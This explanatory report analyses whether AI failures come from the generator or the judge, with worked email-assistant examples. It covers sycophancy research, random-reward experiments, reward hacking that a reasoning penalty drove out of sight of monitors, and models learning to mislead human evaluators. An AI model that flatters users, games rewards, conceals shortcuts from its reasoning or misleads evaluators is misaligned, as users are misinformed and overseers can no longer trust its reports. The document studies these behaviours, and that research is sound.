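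One study tested several judges on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, using four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. A single answer from the model was correct 68.4% of the time.

| Judge | Correct | Gain over a single answer | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | 66.9% | −1.5 | 25.0 |
| Average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 0.7 | 22.8 |
| Best-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 4.3 | 19.2 |
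| Weaver | 87.7% | 19.3 | 4.2 |
| Oracle | 91.9% | 23.5 | 0 |

Papers use the term "generation-verification gap" for two different quantities. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use it for the selection gap, which shrinks with a better judge, while Song and colleagues use it for the gain over the generator's average, which grows. In this table the two quantities always add up to 23.5 points, the gain from a perfect judge.

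A researcher who tried only self-verification would have found no gain and might have concluded that the generator could not produce the correct answers. The oracle's result overstates the generator's ability, since many of the questions were multiple-choice and 100 tries could easily include a lucky guess. But Weaver recovered most of the difference without an answer key for most of the questions.

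### Writing well and judging badly

Some models produce good work that they can't judge. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at writing an acceptable answer but worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. The models also misread their own work. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then said the story contained only one design.

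The paper predicts that a model will judge worse than a person who writes equally well, not that it will judge worse than it writes. In the paper's image tests, models were more accurate at picking the right image than at generating one. The paper still counts this as support because people were better at picking than the models were. Those tests used separate models to generate and to judge, so they can't show whether one model understood its own output.

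A model's measured skill as a judge can depend heavily on which wrong answers the researcher chooses. When GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of an article, it was right every time if the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

A follow-up, *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024), gives an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer as wrong. So a wrong verdict, like a wrong answer, doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. It may use that knowledge in one role but not the other.

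### From a gap to a verdict

If a model's outputs improve when it filters them itself, the generator was making errors that the model's own judgment could catch. Ignorance is a poor explanation for those errors, and the model can fix them without outside knowledge by checking its drafts before the system sends one. But the improvement doesn't show that the model was aware of an error while writing, because a request to check a message draws more attention to possible faults than a request to write one. The evidence from METR comes closer to showing awareness because it concerns actual cheating, but it consists of examples and doesn't measure how often models recognise their own cheating.

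The size of the gap depends on the generator, the verifier, the task and the scoring method. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) advises measuring a verifier's false-positive rate on errors made by the generator it will check, because the verifier may catch artificial errors, or another model's, far more easily.

For the email assistant, that means showing the language model its own 60 acceptable and 40 unacceptable replies and asking the same question about each. Suppose it rejects 36 of the unacceptable replies. If it also accepts 54 of the acceptable ones, 93% of the replies that pass are acceptable, and the model can clearly tell the two kinds apart. If it accepts only 6 of the acceptable ones, 60% of the replies that pass are acceptable, the same as without any check. In that case, the model catches most of the unacceptable replies only because it rejects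 90 of the 100 replies.

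## Is sycophancy the fault of the judge or of the generator?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of the truth. Suppose a customer thanks the email assistant for a refund that never went out, and the assistant replies that it was happy to help.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) documented sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Ignorance can't explain why the assistants often repeated a user's misattribution of a famous poem, because they could name the correct author when asked directly.

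Sycophancy could come from either the generator or the judge. The generator may have learned from its training text to agree with people, before any judge scored its replies. If people like replies that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices will also learn to give agreement high scores.

### Three judges for one deceptive generator

In an experiment on 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues replaced the judge. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The generator was a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, which they prompted to deceive people with subtle, persuasive arguments. They drew 4,096 replies per misconception and compared three ways of choosing one reply.

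The real judge was the preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The second judge was the same model with an added opening exchange, in which the user asks for factual accuracy regardless of the user's own beliefs and the assistant agrees. The third was an oracle that picked a truthful reply whenever the pool contained one. Claude 2 counted a reply as truthful only if it clearly refuted the misconception.

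The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. On the hardest level, the real judge chose a sycophantic reply for about 75% of the misconceptions, and the oracle for about 25%. Averaged over all levels, the prompted judge did somewhat better than the real judge, and the oracle did much better.

Replacing the real judge with the oracle therefore recovers about two-thirds of the failures on the hardest level. Coverage was about 75%, meaning that about three-quarters of cases had at least one truthful reply, and the real judge picked a truthful reply in only a third of those cases. With 33 misconceptions on this level, each percentage has a standard error of about 8 points.

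For the remaining quarter, none of the 4,096 replies refuted the misconception, so no judge could have helped. Under the decision rule, these would count as failures of generation, but the generator was following an instruction to deceive. When the researchers prompted the same model to correct people in another test, it wrote refutations of the misconceptions. Changing the generator's prompt would probably have fixed most of the failures, including those the oracle could not fix. The two-thirds recovery therefore does not measure how much of the sycophancy is the judge's fault.

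Selecting replies with the real judge also produced fewer sycophantic replies than no selection. In this experiment, the generator's prompt caused the sycophancy and the judge removed some of it, though arguably too little.

The prompted judge helps explain why. It has the same weights as the real judge, so it must make its better choices using abilities that the real judge had but did not use by default. Ignorance may explain some of the remaining gap between the prompted judge and the oracle, since the hardest misconceptions were by design the ones Claude 2 was most inclined to believe.

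### How good was the oracle?

The oracle's result may be inflated. The experiment used Claude 2's verdicts both to pick the oracle's reply and to decide whether that reply counted as truthful, so it could not detect a mistaken verdict. If Claude 2 wrongly accepted even one deceptive reply in 10,000 as a refutation, a third of all pools of 4,096 would contain at least one such reply. At one in 1,000, 98% would. The real error rate was probably lower than that, at least for the quarter of the hardest misconceptions where Claude 2 accepted no reply at all. Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of the "misconceptions" may be true.

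Crowdworkers judging the same material, who were not allowed to look anything up, generally preferred truthful replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the Claude 2 preference model preferred a sycophantic reply to a truthful explanation 45% of the time. The researchers had chosen each sycophantic reply in these comparisons by taking the one that another preference model scored highest out of 4,096. This made the falsehoods unusually persuasive, so everyday flattery might be easier to reject.

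### The same judge with an ordinary generator

Sharma and colleagues also ran best-of-n without the deceptive prompt, drawing up to 32 replies from the same helpful-only model. Selecting replies with the Claude 2 preference model made the helpful-only model less likely to change its answers to match a user's suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about a poem. The prompted judge still consistently chose less sycophantic replies than the unprompted one did.

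During reinforcement learning with the same preference model, however, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more and gave more biased feedback on their work. The generator, prompts and optimisation method all differed from those in the best-of-n experiment, so the comparison can't show which caused the reversal. It does show that the same judge can reduce a behaviour in one system but fail to stop it from increasing in another.

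Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, probably contributed. They add that if the judge had strongly discouraged sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, but it did not.

### Sycophancy at earlier stages of training

A few developers publish their models at every stage of training, so researchers can see when sycophancy appears. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) scored three such models on three tests. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training, the stage that teaches a model to favour replies like the preferred ones in a set of comparisons. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by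 4.2 points on average.

These results suggest that the generator is at fault, but they don't rule out a role for judges. Yang and colleagues note that a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data was written by other companies' finished models, which had been through preference training. A judge may have made those models sycophantic, and the new generator may then have learned sycophancy from their replies.

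The origin also seems to depend on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models at different stages of training on multiple-choice questions. Base models already moved towards an answer suggested in the question, and a professor's suggestion moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. But when a user objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training gave way more often. In one model family, models gave way most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training. In another, they gave way more after each stage.

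Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and a wrong alternative 30%, which is odds of 2 to 1, while another gives them 95% and 1%, or 95 to 1. If a user's suggestion makes the odds ten times more favourable to the wrong answer, the first model changes its answer and the second doesn't, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Post-training made the models favour their own answers much more strongly, so a post-trained model can change fewer answers than its base model while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

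Tests of the same model can give very different results. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure by 3.3 points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 12% to 32% and traces it to which models wrote the preferred and rejected replies. Yang and colleagues used written rebuttals to answers about mathematics and medicine, while Blank and colleagues used short challenges to multiple-choice answers.

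### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured the judge's preference separately from what the generator tends to write. For each prompt in which a user expressed a belief, they had a language model write 64 replies under an instruction to agree and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and to correct any error. They scored all 128 with open reward models. The reward tilt is the average score of the agreeing replies minus the average score of the correcting ones.

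The tilt favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers then ran best-of-n with a different generator. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and fell on the others. An average tilt can predict the wrong direction when n is large, according to the covariance formula, but it predicted the right direction in this test.

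These results help explain why selection can either raise or lower sycophancy. Suppose a judge favours agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the rest, and selection is strong enough that the system always gives the kind of reply the judge favours when one is available. If the generator sometimes writes both kinds of reply to every prompt, the system will be sycophantic on 35% of prompts. Selection then raises sycophancy for a generator that starts at 20% and lowers it for one that starts at 60%. An oracle would remove the sycophancy in both cases, so we can't tell from the oracle's result alone whether the original judge raised or lowered it.

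The figure of 30% to 40% has two weaknesses. The instruction to agree may have made replies more encouraging as well as more agreeable, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. Some prompts also contain no false belief, so a judge that rewards agreement on them isn't making a mistake. For example, one prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the templates the user suggests the correct answer.

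### A weak lean in human preferences

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate, for example when a reply endorses a claim that needs correcting. The study examined three datasets of human choices between replies: HH-RLHF, from Anthropic's crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, from public votes; and Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries.

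A language model graded how agreeable each reply was and whether it agreed inappropriately. In the table, each lean is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply showed more of the behaviour, minus the share in which it showed less. The last column covers only pairs in which exactly one reply agreed inappropriately.

| Dataset | Lean towards agreement | Lean towards inappropriate agreement | How often people preferred the inappropriate reply |
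|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +2.3 points | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +2.0 points | 55% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +0.1 points | 50% |

Some differences are larger than the averages suggest. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena leaned towards agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment leaned 2.3 points the other way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the broad explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people.

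Sharma and colleagues had reached a more critical conclusion from 15,000 of the HH-RLHF comparisons, finding that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Yet no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. That is close to the 8-point gap between the 58% in the table and an even split, so the two studies differ more in interpretation than in the size of the effect.

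A weak lean in the data doesn't rule out the judge as a source of sycophancy. In more than 80% of the pairs, either both replies agreed inappropriately or neither did, so these pairs reveal little about how a judge would choose between a reply that does and one that doesn't. A search through thousands of replies may present the judge with many more of these choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model trained on mostly appropriate agreement may learn to associate agreement in general with reward, but they did not train a reward model on the data to test this.

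### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the judge's influence more directly by changing its grading instructions, or rubric, during training. They looked for values that would make a language-model judge favour sycophantic replies, and chose 20, including supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The rubric for social harmony, for example, rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong.

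They used each rubric to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.93% with their opposites, a difference of 2.95 points. It was higher with the emphasising rubric in all 20 pairs. A neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so emphasising the values added about two points.

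Most of the sycophancy appeared whichever rubric the judge used, but this does not show that the generator was mainly responsible, because none of the rubrics was an oracle. Rewarding the opposite of supportiveness is not the same as rewarding truthfulness, and a judge that rewarded only accurate corrections might have removed much more of the sycophancy. Training may also have stopped too early to show the rubric's full effect, since the difference between rubrics was 1.66 points after 500 steps and still growing at 1,000.

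The researchers picked the values to produce an effect. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a badly written rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary rubrics do so.

### Different definitions and different graders

Part of the disagreement over who is to blame comes from what each study counts.

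| Study | A reply counts as sycophantic if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, judge swap | It does not clearly refute the misconception | Claude 2 |
| Shapira and colleagues, reward tilt | The generator wrote it under an instruction to agree | The researchers, through the instruction |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | It fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction | A language model with notes on whether the claim is valid |

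Sharma and colleagues count an evasive reply to a misconception as sycophantic, even if it endorses nothing. Agreement with a correct claim can add to Shapira and colleagues' tilt, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues exclude it because they measure only inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF, excluding appropriate agreement reduces the measured lean from 10.6 points to 2.3.

The measured rate of sycophancy also depends on the grader. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three language models grade the same 28,402 replies, the share flagged as inappropriate agreement ranged from 30.6% to 42.1%, a larger difference than changing the rubric made. They also compared their grader with the majority view of three people on 299 replies. The two agreed on 92% of them, and in all 24 disagreements the grader flagged a reply that the majority did not. The absolute rates of sycophancy are therefore probably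 too high.

Differences between two conditions are more reliable, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both. By all three graders' scores, people preferred the more agreeable reply on average in every dataset. So the choice of grader may change the apparent size of the judge's bias but does not seem to reverse its direction.

### The context as another suspect

Dividing a system into generator, judge and search leaves out what the system knows about the user. Many assistants add a stored profile or earlier conversations to each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect by asking 14 models the same 3,298 questions with and without various kinds of added context. No judge chose between replies.

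Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Removing the profile would therefore reduce the average failure rate by about a quarter.

The controls suggest that the profile's content mattered. A profile of someone else had little effect, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Long personal conversations raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they were someone else's. Putting a long conversation between the right profile and the question weakened the profile's effect.

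The effect is probably smaller than 6.97 points in ordinary use, because the profiles described invented people and a language model wrote each question to exploit something about the person, such as their expertise or political identity. The comparison with 2.95 points for the rubrics also doesn't show that context matters more than the judge. The rubric experiment trained one small model, while the profile experiment tested 14 finished ones, and neither tested the largest possible change.

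An oracle substitution normally holds the context fixed, so it would attribute a failure caused by a profile to one of the other parts. If the email assistant's language model agreed with a customer because of a stored note that the customer disliked contradiction, an oracle judge might still find an honest draft, which would make the reward model look responsible. Rerunning the same message without the note would show the note's effect. If both models receive the note, the researcher should remove it from each separately, since it could affect the language model's drafts, the reward model's preference among them, or both.

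## What changes when the judge is swapped during training?

If developers used the judge in training, it influenced which drafts the generator tends to write. Replacing the judge afterwards does not remove that influence.

### Immediate and historical causes

Suppose the email assistant's language model was trained to maximise the score of a reward model that favoured reassurance, and it now claims in almost every draft that the refund has gone out. An oracle judge could repair few of these failures because the pool rarely contains an honest draft, so the decision rule would classify them as failures of generation. This is correct about the immediate cause, which is the part of the system that produces the failure now. The historical cause is whatever gave the language model the habit, in this case the judge used in training. To test for it, a researcher has to retrain the model from its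 state before that training, using a different judge. The rubric experiment on sycophancy did this with a small model.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Judge in training | Judge at run time | Unacceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 40% |
| Original | Oracle | 35% |
| Oracle | Original | 8% |
| Oracle | Oracle | 4% |

Using an oracle as the judge at run time removes 5 of every 40 failures, while using one during training removes 32. This doesn't prove that training with the original judge caused the failures, because training with an oracle can also remove failures that the starting model already had. The starting model's failure rate helps to distinguish the two cases. If it wrote unacceptable replies 10% of the time, training with the original judge made it worse, but if it already wrote them 40% of the time, that training only failed to correct it.

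Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how a judge's preferences get into a generator. The reward model first learns from pairs of replies that people have compared. It gives each reply a reward r, chosen so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

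average reward − τ × KL,

where KL is the divergence from the starting model and τ sets its cost. The exact solution, which Shapira and colleagues' formula for training also uses, multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ). Suppose a false reassurance scores 0.5 higher than an honest reply, which means people would prefer it 62% of the time. If τ is 0.1, the odds grow 148-fold, and a falsehood that appeared in 1% of the starting model's replies now appears in 60%. A weak preference in the data can therefore become a strong habit.

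Retraining a large model to test every suspected cause of misbehaviour would be very expensive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, which aims to measure how much each pressure in a training run makes a trait more or less common. These measurements could narrow the list of causes to test before anyone retrains the model.

### Random rewards as a placebo

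In a drug trial, some patients receive a placebo because people often improve without the active ingredient. The equivalent for a judge is a reward that contains no information about quality. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. They changed only the reward rule, keeping the starting model, mathematics problems and training method the same.

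The starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | It is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the starting model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
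| Format | It puts something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced 74% of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. A researcher who had run only the version with correct rewards would have credited the whole gain to the answer checker.

Other models responded differently. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with informative rewards, and OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with the ground truth. With random or wrong rewards, the Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse.

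Shao and colleagues trace part of the difference to the models' habit of writing Python code while solving a problem. The models could not run the code, so they predicted its output. The table shows how often each model wrote code before training, its accuracy with and without code, and what happened when the researchers made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of the Python opening, in points |
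|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its use of code to as much as 95.6%. But the one-sentence opening achieved 70% of the same improvement without training, so the model could already do much of what it seemed to learn. Code doesn't explain everything, because when the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500, though the format reward stopped helping. Many of the rewarded wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them may have reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

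Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction because clipping, a safeguard in the training method GRPO, favours whatever the model already tends to write. GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem, then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. With random rewards, these changes would cancel out on average without clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. With a typical limit of 20%, GRPO stops raising the probability of a word that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%, while a word at 90% can rise to 100%. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some unstable runs improved by chance.

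### Was the placebo effect real?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu soon questioned the size of the gains. They compared the starting scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low. Better prompts, sampling settings and ways of reading the model's answers could have produced some of the claimed improvements without training. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* estimates that, after a correction of about 15 points, the gains are roughly 15 points for correct rewards, 10 for incorrect ones, 5 for random ones and zero for the format reward, so the placebo achieved a third of the real judge's effect instead of three-quarters.

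A second objection is contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test problems in earlier training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports a test in which models were given the first 60% of each problem and had to complete the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8%. On a benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model to recall solutions more than to reason.

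Contamination may not be the full explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) models how spurious rewards can improve performance even when the test data are clean. The review also describes evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too, which would make the strength of the starting model the deciding factor. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in their first version, but in their February 2026 revision they attribute the gains to clipping and say that the gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

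*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also removed the problems, training a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt was supplying information that the reward lacked.

Whichever explanation is right, an experiment that swaps the training judge needs a placebo run for comparison, such as one with random rewards. Subtracting the placebo's gain from the real judge's gain gives only a rough measure of what the judge contributed, because the two runs may improve the model in different ways. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first used more code with either random or correct rewards, but with correct rewards it later used less code as its reasoning in words became more accurate.

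### Why the most accurate judge can be a poor teacher

An oracle can be a worse judge to train with than a less accurate reward model, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define a reward model's accuracy as how often it ranks two outputs correctly. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if its reward variance is low, meaning that it gives nearly the same reward to everything the generator writes for a given prompt. A less accurate reward model with higher variance can produce a better generator in the same amount of training.

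Variance matters because of how training works. Each step moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, which is

Cov(r(y), ∇ log π(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability of output y, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. If all outputs have the same reward, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing. Otherwise the step is no larger than the standard deviation of the reward times the typical size of ∇ log π(y).

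Suppose the email assistant's language model writes three kinds of draft, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Draft | Share of drafts | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 50% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| False | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judge A ranks every pair correctly, while judge B can't tell an honest draft from a vague one. But the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.03 with A and 0.5 with B, so the upper limit on the size of a training step is about 16 times higher with B. Under B, the model soon learns to write vague replies instead of false ones, which doubles the average quality from 0.25 to 0.5. Under A, it makes little progress until it happens to write some honest drafts. With enough training, A should lead to higher quality, because B doesn't reward honesty more than vagueness. Continued training against an imperfect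 judge can also reduce quality, as the gold-reward experiments showed. For best-of-n sampling, A is never worse than B, since only the ranking matters.

An answer checker that is always right can have the same weakness. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and the training method draws eight answers at a time, 99.2% of the groups contain no correct answer and provide no training signal. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (2025), a commentary by one of the researchers behind *Spurious Rewards*, also warns against checkers that are too strict. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which can compensate for small differences between rewards but has no effect when they are all equal.

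Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model's scores can vary widely across one generator's outputs but little across another's, so no ranking of judges by their usefulness for training holds for every generator. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory. The original judge may therefore still have been at fault even if retraining with an oracle brings no improvement. Scoring a sample of the starting model's outputs with the oracle before retraining would show whether its rewards vary enough for the model to learn from them.

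### New abilities or likelier outputs?

The results with random rewards revived a debate about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing outputs more likely. One way to test this is to measure coverage at large n. If the starting model also solves a problem given enough tries, training did not create the ability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one try per problem, but fewer when given many. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training methods mostly help a model find solutions it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did expand what a model could solve.

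A calculation shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose the email assistant's base model writes an acceptable draft 30% of the time for 80 ordinary messages and 2% of the time for 20 difficult ones. Training raises the rate for ordinary messages to 90% and lowers the rate for difficult ones to zero. With one draft per message, training raises coverage from 24% to 72%. With 256 drafts, training lowers it from nearly 100% to 80%. The base model is ahead from nine drafts onwards. The decision rule would count the 20 difficult messages as generation failures, although the model could write acceptable replies to them before training.

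One objection to coverage is that it counts lucky guesses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if a language model also judged the reasoning to be correct. On that measure, training helped at every number of tries they examined. The result depends on how well the language model judged the reasoning. A checker that scores only final answers can't reward good reasoning directly. As Wang and colleagues point out, it may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

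A second objection is that most of these studies trained small models for a short time. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many tries it got. Interconnects similarly notes that academic projects use far less computing power for reinforcement learning than the leading companies do. Go programs also learned to exceed human ability from rewards alone.

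Later work has not settled the matter. A revised version of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites 2026 evidence that this kind of training mainly activates or rearranges abilities the base model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* treats the question as one of reachability and uses random rewards to measure how much of a task a model can learn with no information about which answers are correct.

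Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. The exact solution to the training objective gives zero probability to any output that started at zero, but a language model gives almost every output some tiny probability. Training that raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in two has only made an existing output more likely, but no practical number of tries would have found that answer before.

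Likewise, a model can learn to exploit a flaw in its judge only if it sometimes produces an output that triggers the flaw. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning to cheat on its rewards even after researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did not resist. Testing a flawed judge with one generator may therefore give false reassurance about another.

### A penalty that taught a model to hide its shortcuts

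Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accidental swap at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning during one training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

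If those features track actual hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who read only the reasoning would probably have concluded that the penalty was working.

Google also had something close to a control, a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison does not establish that the penalty also caused the 26% rise in hacking, because it covers only what the model wrote about hacks and not how many it committed.

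The habit would also be hard to diagnose afterwards by replacing the judge. Even a judge that read the model's reasoning perfectly could miss a hack that the reasoning doesn't mention. The failure would then look like a limit of monitoring, even though a training penalty caused it. A judge that examined the solution itself could still find the hack.

Penalties on a model's final output may sometimes change its reasoning, even when the reasoning is hidden from the judge. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on simple artificial tasks, penalised models for mentioning in their final output that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, although the penalty never applied there. Google's comparison run did not show this effect, perhaps because its penalty or tasks were different.

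Other parts of the training method can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used open models to repeat an experiment in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. When training included a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, the models still cheated but wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to what the starting model would have written while the rewards changed the solutions. Without the penalty, the models showed more misalignment in other tests. The researchers changed only how far training could move the model, so swapping judges would not have revealed the cause.

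## How far can a human or a stronger model be trusted as the oracle?

The stand-in's errors distort the result of a substitution. Suppose the email assistant sends 100 bad replies even though each pool of drafts contains an acceptable one, so the reward model is at fault every time. A researcher replaces the reward model with a person who recognises the acceptable draft 70% of the time. The person repairs 70 failures but finds nothing worth sending in the other 30 pools, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the language model wrote no acceptable reply in those cases.

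The stand-in can also approve a bad draft. Suppose another 100 failures have no acceptable draft, and the person approves a bad one for 20 of them. An independent check of the final replies would still count those 20 as failures. But if the person's own approval decides what counts as repaired, the total comes to 90 repairs out of 200. That is close to the correct figure of 100, even though 50 of the 200 verdicts are wrong.

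### People misled by training

A person's error rate can change when the generator changes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people check a language model's work from before and after reinforcement learning in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. The researchers took the correct verdicts from annotators who had read the passages without a time limit and from the programming benchmark's full tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

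The question task used two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The programming task rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators usually wrote only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
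|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
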